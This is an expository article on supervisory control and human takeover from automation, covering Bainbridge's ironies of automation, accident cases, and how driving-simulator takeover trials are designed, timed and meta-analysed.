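# Takeover-time experiments and out-of-the-loop performance in supervisory control

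## Supervisory control and Bainbridge's argument about taking over

In supervisory control, a machine does a task while a person sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do power station operators and, increasingly, car drivers. Eventually the person has to take over, which means control passes from the machine to the person while the task is still running. Because a car or an aircraft keeps moving during a takeover, researchers have used simulators to time how long people need. The takeover time runs from the takeover request (the machine's signal to resume control), or from the critical event itself if no request comes, to the person's first deliberate control input. Researchers also measure how safely the person controls the machine afterwards, since people can take over quickly but control it badly.

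The term "supervisory control" comes from a comparison with managing staff. A supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, describe computers in the place of the staff. Their simplest case is an elevator with automatic doors, which an attendant overrides by pressing the "door open" button when a passenger is coming. A nuclear power station is a much harder case. In an extreme emergency, its safeguards start electronically, inserting boron rods and injecting coolant at high pressure, and the operators take the follow-up actions. The operators manage less threatening failures entirely themselves. Unlike the elevator attendant, who can see everything that bears on the decision, they have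 to work out the plant's condition from instruments before they know what to do.

Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Takeover research is about the step from monitoring to intervening. In supervisory control strictly defined, the computer senses the effects of its own actions and corrects them without waiting for anybody, which engineers call closing the control loop. The phrase "out of the loop" comes from this usage and describes a supervisor who is no longer acting on the process and has lost track of what it is doing. Driving researchers used the phrase without agreeing on its meaning. Merat, Seppelt and colleagues (2018), in *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving*, proposed defining it by whether the driver has physical control of the vehicle and how far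 the driver is monitoring the situation. A driver with hands in lap and eyes on the road, for example, has given up physical control but may still know exactly what is going on.

The usual term for that knowledge is situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, which the engineering society IEEE repeats on its page *Situational Awareness*, has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone may see brake lights at once, take a moment longer to grasp that the whole lane has stopped, and longer still to judge whether the car will stop in time. Slides from 2000 by Endsley's firm, SA Technologies, similarly divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that the system has failed and working out what state it is in.

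In cars, the driver's share of the work depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, and most takeover experiments concern Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout because the system cannot recognise every event. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does the whole driving task under set conditions. The driver may do other things instead of supervising, but must respond to a takeover request or to an obvious fault, such as a broken suspension part, even if the fault triggers no request. The levels describe expected roles, so a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road still has the duty to watch it. By definition, a Level 3 car issues its request early enough for the driver to respond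 appropriately, but SAE International does not specify how many seconds that requires, and much of the driving research tries to find out.

### Bainbridge's premises

The reasons to expect trouble when people take over from automation are older than automated cars. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. She observed that designers tend to see operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. Operators are left with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate. They must also monitor the automatic system and take over, or call someone more experienced, when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation itself makes people worse at both monitoring and taking over.

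Bainbridge begins with the decay of control skill. Studies had found that experienced plant operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly and in very few actions, while novices overshoot and correct repeatedly. She argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so an expert who has only been monitoring may have become a novice again. Such an operator also has trouble telling whether a swinging reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own last correction. Bainbridge cites evidence for the gap between experts and novices but none for the decay itself. She also gives no rate of decay, which would be needed to decide how often operators should retrain. She adds that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and reports a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual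 operators, which the next generation would not have.

Knowledge of the current state is a separate matter, and it takes time to build. In Bainbridge's account, a working operator keeps in mind where the process is heading and what to do about it, based on earlier predictions and decisions, rather than raw readings. As evidence, she cites the custom that operators of manual plants might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once can do so only on minimum information. The half hour is a customary figure rather than a measurement, and it does not transfer to a motorway, where the relevant facts are fewer and change faster. The claim that supervisors need some minimum time, and are partly guessing if they act sooner, applies in both settings.

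After an accident, it is hard to tell whether an operator had lost skill or lacked knowledge. Barry Strauch, an investigator at the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a cruise-ship accident in a 2017 paper also titled *Ironies of Automation*. The captain and staff captain had entered the wrong sea state into the ship's navigation system, raised its steering limit to silence some alarms, and handed the watch to the second mate. Within minutes the ship was turning more and more sharply. The mate disengaged the system and steered by hand, as operators learn to do when a system behaves in an unfamiliar way. His corrections enlarged the swings until the ship heeled 24 degrees, injuring 298 of the 4,454 people on board. Strauch thinks the accident happened almost exactly as Bainbridge predicted, including the oscillation. But nothing in his account suggests that the mate's steering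 skill had declined, and the mate's ignorance of the settings explains the accident at least as well.

On monitoring, Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Detecting unlikely faults is therefore a job for an alarm, but she asks who will notice when the alarm stops working. Having operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write numbers down without taking them in.

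Alarms also do not help operators understand what is wrong. When an oil pipeline ruptured near Marshall, Michigan, in 2010, alarms reached the control room in Edmonton almost immediately. According to Strauch, the controllers thought the alarms indicated a harmless gap in the flow, and they kept to that diagnosis for over 17 hours. They twice ran the pumps to close the supposed gap, which pushed more oil out of the break. More than 800,000 gallons spilled. Their supervisors agreed with the wrong diagnosis. Bainbridge might have expected this, since she had pointed out that a supervisor who has not been reviewing the relevant knowledge is no better placed to take over.

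Bainbridge's most radical premise is that when designers can fully specify a decision, no person can check in real time that the computer is following its rules, because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors against more exact criteria. The supervisor can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. And if the owners installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, the supervisor's disagreement is weak evidence that the computer is wrong. Bainbridge calls the supervisor's job "an impossible task". But checking is sometimes easier than doing. A driver who could not steer as precisely as the car can still see it leaving its lane. The premise therefore applies fully only where the supervisor has no independent way of recognising a bad result.

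Finally, the machine handles ordinary conditions, so when a person has to step in, something is probably wrong with the process and the remedy is likely to be unusual. Bainbridge infers that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, whereas automation has had the opposite effect.

### What a trial can test

Four of these premises are empirical, and experimenters can test them with timed trials in a simulator. The premise about checking a better decision-maker is mostly a matter of logic, though a trial can show which wrong decisions people catch.

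| Premise | Trial that tests it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Control skill fades without use | The same operators before and after a long spell without manual practice, with equal information each time | Number of corrections, overshoot, time to settle |
| Knowledge of the current state takes time to build | Takeovers after different amounts of time to look around | Takeover time, and steadiness of control afterwards |
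| People miss rare events | A long watch with an unannounced failure, compared with people controlling by hand | Whether they notice, and how long they take |
| Takeovers come when the process is abnormal | The same takeover in calm and in abnormal, busy conditions | Difference in delay and in errors |
| Nobody can check a better decision-maker in real time | Planted wrong decisions; timing alone cannot settle the premise | Share of errors caught before they take effect |

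The results that Bainbridge and Strauch cite mostly support her argument. Strauch reports an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automatic one. He also describes a driving-simulator study by Larsson and colleagues, in which drivers of highly automated cars took considerably longer than manual drivers to brake for a vehicle cutting in, whether or not they had used the technology before. But Bainbridge also cites a result by Ephrath and Young in which people did better by hand when they had a single loop to control, and better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. A trial that gives the manual group no other tasks will therefore tend to make manual control look better than it is.

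Most driving trials make drivers take over unexpectedly, so their results mix the effects of missing knowledge and surprise. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (2018) avoids this by letting drivers in a simulator choose when to take back control and overtake, with no urgency. Those using partial automation took an extra second before changing lanes, but their position and speed were still less steady throughout the manoeuvre. The experimenters concluded that a second was not enough to regain full situation awareness. Unsteady driving is only indirect evidence of what a driver knows, but surprise cannot explain it here.

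### Her remedies and her rule for speed

Bainbridge recommended changes to automated systems rather than a return to manual control. For monitoring, she recommended alarms, "even alarms on alarms", but warned that a mass of flashing red lights confuses people. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. Strauch gives the example of a Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet. The autopilot held the course with larger and larger inputs until it reached its limit, sounded an alert and disengaged. The aircraft went into a steep spiral dive, and the pilots recovered it only seconds before it would have hit the sea. Bainbridge added that where a person has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by methods and at a rate that the person can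 follow, even if that is technically less efficient.

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift to preserve skill. Where that is impossible, operators need a simulator. A primitive one can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but only a high-fidelity one can teach fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses to particular faults. Perhaps the final irony, she wrote, is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on operator training.

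None of this helps if there is no time to act, so Bainbridge bases the response on how fast the failure develops. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Some processes, such as flying an aircraft, have to keep running. If such a process can be left alone for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and respond. If there is less time, drilled manual responses may provide some more, provided that the operators practise often on a good simulator and the designers understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category. If the response takes more actions than the operator can fit in, the machine must perform some of them. Failures that happen within a few seconds and without warning require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process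 should not be built.

Bainbridge's reason for the last part is that when no earlier change gives warning of the failure, even an operator who has been controlling the process all along has no useful knowledge to draw on. The rule therefore holds even with a more attentive supervisor or a better display. Strauch misreads "reliable automatic response" as an operator's practised reflexes. Bainbridge is choosing between manual and automatic action in this passage, and she covers drilled human responses separately, in her discussion of slower failures.

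Bainbridge's rule has no figures for the range between "a few seconds" and "several minutes". Many important takeovers in cars and aircraft fall within that range, as do some decisions to stop a weapon. Takeover-time experiments are the obvious way to supply the missing figures.

### Strauch's assessment, and an objection

More than three decades after Bainbridge's paper, Strauch judged that the ironies remained unresolved. He reasoned that because nobody can guarantee a system free of unforeseen faults, companies, regulators and the public will keep insisting on a human operator, who will keep facing the difficulties Bainbridge described. Monitoring is the clearest case. In New York in 1984, Amsterdam in 2009 and San Francisco in 2013, airliners crashed or ran off the runway after pilots left their airspeed to an automatic throttle and failed to notice that it was wrong. Investigators had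 published the lesson after the first accident. Lack of practice is another difficulty. The airline in the San Francisco crash discouraged even occasional manual flying, the opposite of Bainbridge's remedy. Strauch adds an irony of his own, that designers keep adding functions faster than training can cover them, so people qualify to operate systems they do not fully understand, as the cruise ship's officers did.

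His evidence consists largely of accidents, several of which he helped to investigate, so it mostly leaves out takeovers that went well. He also acknowledges that flying has become safer. Two or three major air transport accidents a year were not unusual in the United States when Bainbridge wrote. By the time he was writing, the country's last fatal commercial jet accident had been four years earlier, in San Francisco. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with that record because it concerns how people perform in the failures that remain, and that performance can stay just as poor while the system becomes much safer overall.

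In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, the safety researchers Erik Hollnagel and Sidney Dekker (2024) apply Bainbridge's notion of irony to her own discipline. They argue that the field has always judged people by the standards of machines, and so treats the variability of human performance as a liability to train or design away. They call this variability "an indispensable asset", because the real job always differs from the one designers imagined and people make the system function by adapting. In one of their examples, a study of operating rooms by Cook and Woods, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before every heart-bypass operation to be able to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker also say that Bainbridge did not explicitly address the substitution principle,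 the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest.

This last point is only literally true. Bainbridge never uses the term, but she does say that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder, and she rejects simply assigning to people and machines whatever each does best. She also wanted training in general strategies because procedures cannot cover every case, so she was not calling for less human variability. Improvisation can do harm, since the second mate on the cruise ship was adapting too. The paper is an essay with cases and gives no count of how often improvisation rescues a system and how often it wrecks one.

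Adaptation takes time, so the objection gives no reason to relax Bainbridge's rule for failures that need a response within seconds. It is a valid criticism, though, of how researchers score takeovers when there is more time. A supervisor may then pause to look around, or solve the problem in a way the experimenter had not planned for, and researchers who score only speed and steadiness will count either as a poor takeover.

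## Designing a takeover trial and choosing what to time

In a takeover trial, a driver sits in a real or simulated automated car until it meets a situation it cannot handle. The experimenter decides how much warning the driver gets, which is called the time budget. The time budget and the takeover time start at the same moment, and the budget ends when the car would hit something or reach another limit. After taking over, the driver has only the rest of the budget to brake or change lanes.

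Many later trials have borrowed from a small one that the Technical University of Munich ran with BMW. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) examined how early a car must ask a driver who is paying no attention to the road to take back control. They compared time budgets of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with less time responded faster but generally worse.

### Setting up the trial

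Experimenters first choose between a simulator, a test track and a public road. Nearly all choose a simulator, which can present every driver with the same wreck without endangering anyone. Only five of the 129 studies in the field's main meta-analysis, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), used a real car. The International Organization for Standardization gives general guidance in a two-part technical report, *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020), usually known as ISO 21959. Part 2 treats the choice of site as a trade-off between realism and safety.

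Gold and colleagues used a complete car body on a moving platform, with a 180-degree view of the road, working mirrors and three cameras trained on the driver. Thirty-two BMW employees wore eye trackers while riding in the automated car, and each experienced one real takeover. Their average age was under 28, and three quarters were men.

It is unclear how much the briefing affects takeover performance. ISO cites some studies in which knowledge of a system's limits changed performance and others in which instructions had little effect. People who have been through a few takeovers understand the system better and perform better, but long use with hardly any takeovers can lead people to trust the system too much. ISO suggests screening participants by questionnaire and giving them controlled information about the system. Gold and colleagues began with a practice drive, in which participants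 drove by hand, switched the automation on and off, and learned what the takeover request looked and sounded like. The experimenters then told them that the system was flawless and did not need watching unless it issued a request. That briefing suits a worst-case test of conditional automation (Level 3) but would be wrong for partial automation (Level 2).

The car then drove itself along a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h, overtaking slower vehicles. This phase lasted about 14 minutes on average.

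Meanwhile, the driver needs a non-driving task, something to do instead of driving or watching the road. Gold and colleagues chose the Surrogate Reference Task, a standard visual search exercise, and added a score graph to motivate participants. Participants worked for 30 seconds at a time, with a minute's rest in between. Half used a handheld tablet and half used a screen in the centre console. The position of the screen made no significant difference.

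A standard task makes trials easier to compare, but it omits some features of real driving. ISO notes that a driver may keep typing an email after the takeover request to finish it, whereas few people feel the need to finish a search exercise. Real drivers may also have reclined the seat or crossed their legs, and need time to get back into position. A trial with no task is not a neutral baseline either. In a study by Neubauer and colleagues, cited by ISO, drivers using a phone braked sooner after a takeover than drivers with no task, possibly because the phone kept them alert.

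Gold and colleagues blocked the car's lane with a crash. A vehicle in front hid the wreck, then swerved aside at the moment of the takeover request, which was a tone and an icon on the instrument panel. The car was travelling at 120 km/h, so the wreck was about 167 metres away for drivers given five seconds' warning and 233 metres away for those given seven. Drivers could stop or move into the middle lane, which the experimenters had kept free of other traffic.

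Hiding the wreck kept drivers from noticing it early if they happened to glance at the road. If the hazard and the takeover request appear at different times, researchers can't tell which one the driver responded to. Zhang and colleagues rejected 16 papers for this reason, giving the example of a trial in which the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request.

A second group of 17 employees drove the same road by hand as a baseline. The wreck came into view at the same distance, but these drivers heard no tone. Gold and Bengler's *Taking Over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles* (2014), which gives advice on running such trials, treats the moment the obstacle becomes visible as the most critical thing to match between the two groups. Gold and Bengler would rather have an obstacle appear from nowhere, even though this is less realistic, than let the manual drivers see it sooner.

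### What to time

The experimenter can separately time several of the driver's actions after the request. An eye tracker records the first glance away from the task and then the first look at the road. Sensors or cameras show when the hands reach the wheel. Steering and pedal data show when the driver makes the first deliberate input, which ends the takeover time.

Deciding which input is deliberate takes some judgement, because drivers also touch the controls by accident or to steady the car. Gold and colleagues counted an input as deliberate once the steering wheel had turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal had moved through 10% of its travel. Below those limits, they reasoned, steering only stabilises the car and braking has no evident effect on its speed. Their drivers took the following mean times from the request, with standard deviations in brackets where the researchers gave them:

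| Stage | 5 s budget | 7 s budget |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes on the road | 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| Hands on the wheel | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s (0.34) | 3.10 s (0.66) |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s (0.66) | 3.65 s (1.33) |

Lu et al. (2017) report that, on average, drivers in the same trial looked away from the task after 0.5 seconds and scanned the mirror after about 3 seconds. Steering began at around the same time as the mirror scan, so some drivers may have started to turn before checking the mirror. Gold and colleagues write that braking began about a second before steering, but the gap between their reported means is only 0.2 seconds with the shorter time budget and 0.55 seconds with the longer.

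Choosing another end point can change the conclusion as well as the measured time. Drivers with two extra seconds took only 0.3 seconds longer to put their hands on the wheel, so by that measure the time budget seems hardly to matter. But they took almost 1.4 seconds longer to start steering deliberately.

Hands on the wheel are also weak evidence that the driver is ready, because grasping the wheel seems to be almost a reflex. In an experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, which ISO cites, reading the news or watching a video did not delay drivers in grasping the wheel after a takeover request, but their steering afterwards was significantly worse.

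ISO 21959 leaves the end point of takeover time partly open. Under Part 1, the clock starts at the time stamp of the takeover request. If a fault such as a flat tyre occurs without a request, the clock can start at the first sign a driver could perceive. Part 2 describes the time measure as the response time of "significant driver intervention" to the request. This usually means a substantial action on the steering or pedals, but pressing the button that switches off the automation can also count, depending on the car's design. The definition does not set a minimum steering angle. The first edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2018) says that experimenters should describe their thresholds, but the report is informative, so compliance is voluntary.

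Researchers have used the definition of takeover time in two ways. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) found that some stop timing when the driver physically returns to the controls, by grasping the wheel or pressing a button, and others at the first conscious steering or braking. Liang and colleagues chose the second, partly because the time drivers take to return their hands to the controls barely changes between situations. That is a good reason if the aim is to learn how the situation affects the driver.

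Published papers differ in which event they time, what threshold they use and what they call the measure. Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers on Level 3 takeovers in *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (2021). Thirty timed the moment when the automation switched off, 25 timed the driver's first manoeuvre, and 14 timed the return of hands or feet to the controls. The thresholds they list range from 0.25 to 10 degrees of steering and from 0.036% to 10% of brake travel. The most common pair was Gold and colleagues' 2 degrees and 10%. "Reaction time" means the start of the manoeuvre in one paper and hands on the wheel in another.

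How much the threshold matters depends on the manoeuvre. In an emergency swerve, the wheel turns through all these angles quickly, so the choice of threshold probably shifts the measured takeover time by a fraction of a second. When the driver only has to hold the lane, a hand settling on the wheel might turn it a quarter of a degree, and the driver might never turn it 10 degrees. Gold and Bengler acknowledge that their thresholds do not suit takeovers in which steadying the car is the correct response.

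Cao and colleagues propose sorting all the measures into three stages. In orientation, the driver notices the request and looks up. In initiation, the driver decides what to do and begins doing it. In execution, the driver completes the manoeuvre. They place the return of the hands in the second stage, among conscious actions, which is hard to reconcile with Zeeb's result. They also recommend that every paper specify exactly how it calculated its measures and over what period, which would do more to make results comparable than the three stages would.

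### Faster but worse

The drivers given seven seconds to take over braked about one second later than those given five, but still had more time for the manoeuvre, about 3.9 seconds compared with 2.9.

Drivers with a seven-second time budget drove better than those with five seconds by most of Gold and colleagues' criteria. The five-second drivers braked more often and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of them were so pressed for time that they came to an unnecessary full stop or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Even with seven seconds, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was clear in the experiment, but on a real motorway a driver who didn't look could have hit a car in the blind spot.

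The acceleration data are less convincing. Gold and colleagues combined braking and sideways acceleration into one figure and used its peak to indicate how close the tyres came to losing grip. The peak averaged 6.81 m/s² with a five-second budget and 5.67 m/s² with a seven-second budget. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of 15 and 13 drivers were too small to detect anything but a large difference. The finding that shorter budgets produce worse takeovers therefore depends mainly on counts of what a few drivers did.

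Automated and manual drivers differed much more clearly. Manual drivers' peak acceleration averaged 2.89 m/s² when the wreck appeared five seconds ahead and 1.78 m/s² at seven seconds, both significantly lower than in the automated groups. Having more time left for the manoeuvre does not fully explain the difference. Manual drivers in the five-second condition had about 3.8 seconds left when they first acted, slightly less than the automated drivers who braked in the seven-second condition, but their peak acceleration was half as high. Gold and colleagues concluded that two extra seconds could not completely make up for having been out of the loop. The manual drivers had been watching the road and presumably already had some idea of what was around them.

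The baseline was very small. Simulator sickness and technical problems left 13 of the 17 manual drivers, only five of them in the five-second condition. One of those five changed lanes 3.7 seconds before the wreck came into view, and the mean response time for the other four was 1.23 seconds.

Gold and colleagues also excluded four drivers in the automated condition because the eye tracker showed that the accident scene had drawn their attention. Excluding them makes sense in a worst-case test of distraction, but it means the published times do not represent a normal mix of drivers, some of whom look up from time to time.

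### Faults that bias the times

Gold and colleagues gave each person one takeover, which avoided the most widespread problem, that people get faster with practice. In 92 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the same people went through several conditions, and on average drivers took control a full second faster the second time than the first. That is a large error when the average takeover time across all the studies was under three seconds. Gold and Bengler found that drivers improved even when the second event looked different, so changing the scenery does not solve the problem. Varying the order of the conditions spreads the practice evenly, which protects a comparison between, say, phone users and readers. But the average still describes people who have practised, unlike drivers who have to take over only once every few months. Trials with one takeover per person need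 many more participants, which is why experimenters often avoid them.

Expectation has a similar effect. In Zhang and colleagues' analysis, drivers were about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request, either because it came on a schedule or because they could see the weather or traffic changing. This figure comes from five studies at most. Participants in any takeover trial have some reason to expect an event, especially if they practised with the request that morning.

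Most trials are also short compared with a real journey. Gold and colleagues' trial lasted 14 minutes, about half as long as people can sustain attention according to the vigilance research that Bainbridge cited. ISO warns that long, monotonous drives make people drowsy and let their minds wander. Drowsiness impaired takeovers in some experiments but had no significant effect in others, so its effect remains uncertain. Drivers also become drowsy faster in a simulator than on the road, so an hour in a simulator is not equivalent to an hour on the road. Zhang and colleagues could not examine the effect of drive length because too many papers did not report it.

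A driver who hits the obstacle without touching the controls has no takeover time, and Zhang and colleagues found that researchers leave such drivers out of the mean. If eight of ten drivers take over after three seconds and the other two crash without reacting, the published mean is three seconds, the same as if all ten had taken over in that time. Shorter time budgets make the distortion worse because they remove the slowest drivers from the mean. A fairer report would give the share of drivers who responded in time alongside the mean.

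All these faults tend to make published times too short. Simulators may make them too long, because people who know they cannot be hurt have less reason to hurry. Evidence from real cars does not yet show how large this effect is. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in the mostly simulated studies of the meta-analysis. But manufacturers' test drivers are trained and paid to watch the road, so the difference may have little to do with simulators. Since nobody knows how far the biases offset one another, simulator trials are more reliable evidence of which conditions slow people down than of how many seconds a driver needs on the road.

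### A checklist for published takeover times

- When did the clock start, and could the driver see the hazard before then?
- What stopped the clock? It may have been hands on the wheel, a button press, or steering and braking beyond a stated threshold.
- How long was the time budget? People given more time usually take more.
- Did each driver take over only once? If not, does the paper give separate figures for the first takeover?
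- How long had the car been driving itself, and what was the driver doing?
- What had the experimenters told the driver to expect?
- How many people failed to respond, and whom did the researchers exclude?
- Did the trial take place in a simulator or a real car, and were the participants ordinary drivers, students or company staff?
- Does the paper report the spread of times, including the slowest drivers, and how well people drove after taking over?

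## How long drivers take when the car asks them to take over

The average takeover time in published driving trials is 2.72 seconds, according to Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 520 mean times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The means range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A trial by Politis and colleagues is at the slow end because the car counted down for 60 seconds, so drivers had no need to hurry. Drivers in a trial by de Winter and colleagues took 0.87 seconds, but they only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared.

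The average of 2.72 seconds depends heavily on which situations researchers chose to test. More than half of the 520 means come from highly urgent trials, in which drivers had eight seconds or less before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible. Thirty-four come from trials with no takeover request. Zhang and colleagues also gave every mean equal weight, whether it came from 20 people or more than 100, so the average describes a typical trial condition rather than a typical driver.

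### Comparing the trials

Zhang and colleagues analysed the trials in three ways. The most direct was to compare pairs of conditions within the same study. If experimenters give drivers a phone and change nothing else, any systematic difference in takeover time must come from the phone. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences wherever at least four studies had made the same comparison.

| Change in conditions | Change in mean takeover time | Five studies or fewer? |
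|---|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s | |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s | |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with alert and without a task | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Hands-free visual task, compared with no task | +0.29 s | |
| Takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 s | |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | |
| Sound, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |
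| Vibration, compared with a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Yes |

Even the best-supported of these figures rests on only 17 studies. For the second analysis, Zhang and colleagues looked for correlations across all 520 means, which uses far more data but can mislead because certain conditions tend to occur together. Average takeover time was longer in trials with a takeover request (2.75 seconds) than in trials without one (2.40 seconds), even though requests speed people up when everything else is equal. This is probably because trials without a request mostly involved partial automation (Level 2), where drivers have to watch the road anyway. Complicated manoeuvres also seemed to produce faster takeovers, probably because experimenters usually tested them in urgent situations.

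The third analysis, a linear mixed-effects model, estimated the effects of many conditions together and allowed for some studies producing slower times than others for unrecorded reasons. In all three analyses, people took over more slowly when the situation was less urgent and when they had been using a handheld device.

### What the driver was doing

A handheld device delays drivers far more than a hands-free visual task does, which suggests that much of the delay is physical. In a separate experiment, Zhang and other colleagues found that drivers needed more time to move their arms from the task to the controls than to notice and process the request, especially when their arms had to move a long way.

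A later meta-analysis of 42 papers, *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), found similar results. It classifies tasks by whether they occupy the eyes, ears, hands or mind. Tasks that occupied the eyes and mind lengthened takeover time, and those that also occupied the hands lengthened it more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant effect of hand movements themselves, such as tapping on a fixed screen. The two results are compatible if many of the manual tasks in the 42 papers involved holding a phone or tablet.

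Tasks that leave the eyes and hands free seem to matter much less. Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect of listening or of mental load. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *When Context Dominates*, a simulator study at Villanova University. Each of their 38 drivers went through six conditions. In three, a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other three, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. Before the takeover, drivers had no task, held a conversation, or did a spoken memory exercise. Drivers with no task took 15.1 seconds to deal with the pedestrian and 8.6 seconds to deal with the blocked lane. Conversation and the memory exercise changed these times by less than a second, which was not statistically significant.

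Azimi and colleagues measured these times from the driver's first control input, which is where takeover time ends, until the driver had cleared the hazard, so they are not takeover times. The type of hazard affected how long the manoeuvre lasted, partly because a driver can change lanes around a wreck but may have to wait to see where a pedestrian is going. The experiment also provides no evidence about phone use or reading, because none of its tasks required drivers to hold or look at anything.

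A side result of the study is that drivers with no task rated the takeover as more mentally demanding than did drivers who had been doing the memory exercise, so having no task does not necessarily mean a driver is rested. Azimi and colleagues suggest that watching an automated car for rare events is itself a strain, or that the drivers with a task neglected it and watched the road.

### Warnings, practice and age

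A driver who is looking at something else can easily miss a light on the dashboard, and drivers who do see it may not think it urgent. In a small simulator study of automation failures, everybody received both a sound and a visual warning, but half reported not seeing the visual one, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Report Analyzes Human Reaction Time to Autonomous Vehicle Failures*. A driver can hear a sound from any direction, and a vibrating seat works even if the driver is watching a film with the volume up. Driving is also mainly a visual task, so sound and vibration compete less with it for attention, according to *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* by Stanton, Eriksson and colleagues.

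The advantage of sound is probably smaller than the 1.41 seconds in the table. In Zhang and colleagues' model, which draws on all the trials, it is about half a second in an urgent takeover. It was smaller still in a trial by Yoon and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues include in their review. Drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds after a visual signal and 2.32 seconds after a sound.

Once a warning has the driver's attention, making it more informative does not seem to save time. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit from signals that indicate where the hazard is. Stanton and colleagues gave 25 drivers a vibrating seat. In some drives, they also projected graphics onto the road scene to highlight the slow vehicle ahead or show whether the next lane was free. The graphics did not speed up the drivers' first reaction, but some helped drivers choose correctly between braking and changing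 lanes.

Practice saves more time than most improvements to the warning, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers focus on preparing and training drivers. Practice also helps in non-urgent takeovers on real roads. In *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) had 20 people drive in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco, with a person secretly standing in for the automation, and the participants took over faster with repetition. Neither finding shows how long the benefit lasts.

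Age has no clear effect on takeover time, even though people generally process information more slowly as they get older. Six studies in the meta-analysis compared age groups directly, including one with average ages of 20 and 70, and found no consistent difference. Across all the trials, groups with a higher average age were somewhat slower, but they also tended to face less urgent situations, in which drivers of all ages take longer.

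Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers compensate by becoming less absorbed in other tasks and by taking over promptly even when they could wait. The evidence for this is mixed. In urgent trials by Körber and colleagues, older drivers in light traffic took over in 2.41 seconds and younger ones in 2.58. But when Li and colleagues gave drivers something to read and no reason to hurry, the older group took 4.33 seconds and the younger group 3.61. If older drivers took over early out of caution, one would expect them to have been faster. The oldest participants in these trials were mostly around 70, so the findings may not hold for drivers in their eighties.

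### A worked example

Zhang and colleagues' model can estimate the average takeover time for a given combination of conditions. It predicts the natural logarithm of the time in seconds:

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 (Level 3 or higher) − 0.213 (sound) − 0.180 (vibration) + 0.098 (visual task) + 0.231 (handheld device) + 0.182 (other road users) − 0.219 (medium urgency) or − 0.466 (high urgency)

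Each term counts only if its condition applies. Suppose a Level 3 car sounds a takeover request in an urgent situation while the driver is watching a film on a fixed screen, and there is no other traffic to consider. The sum is 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766. Raising e to that power gives a takeover time of 2.15 seconds.

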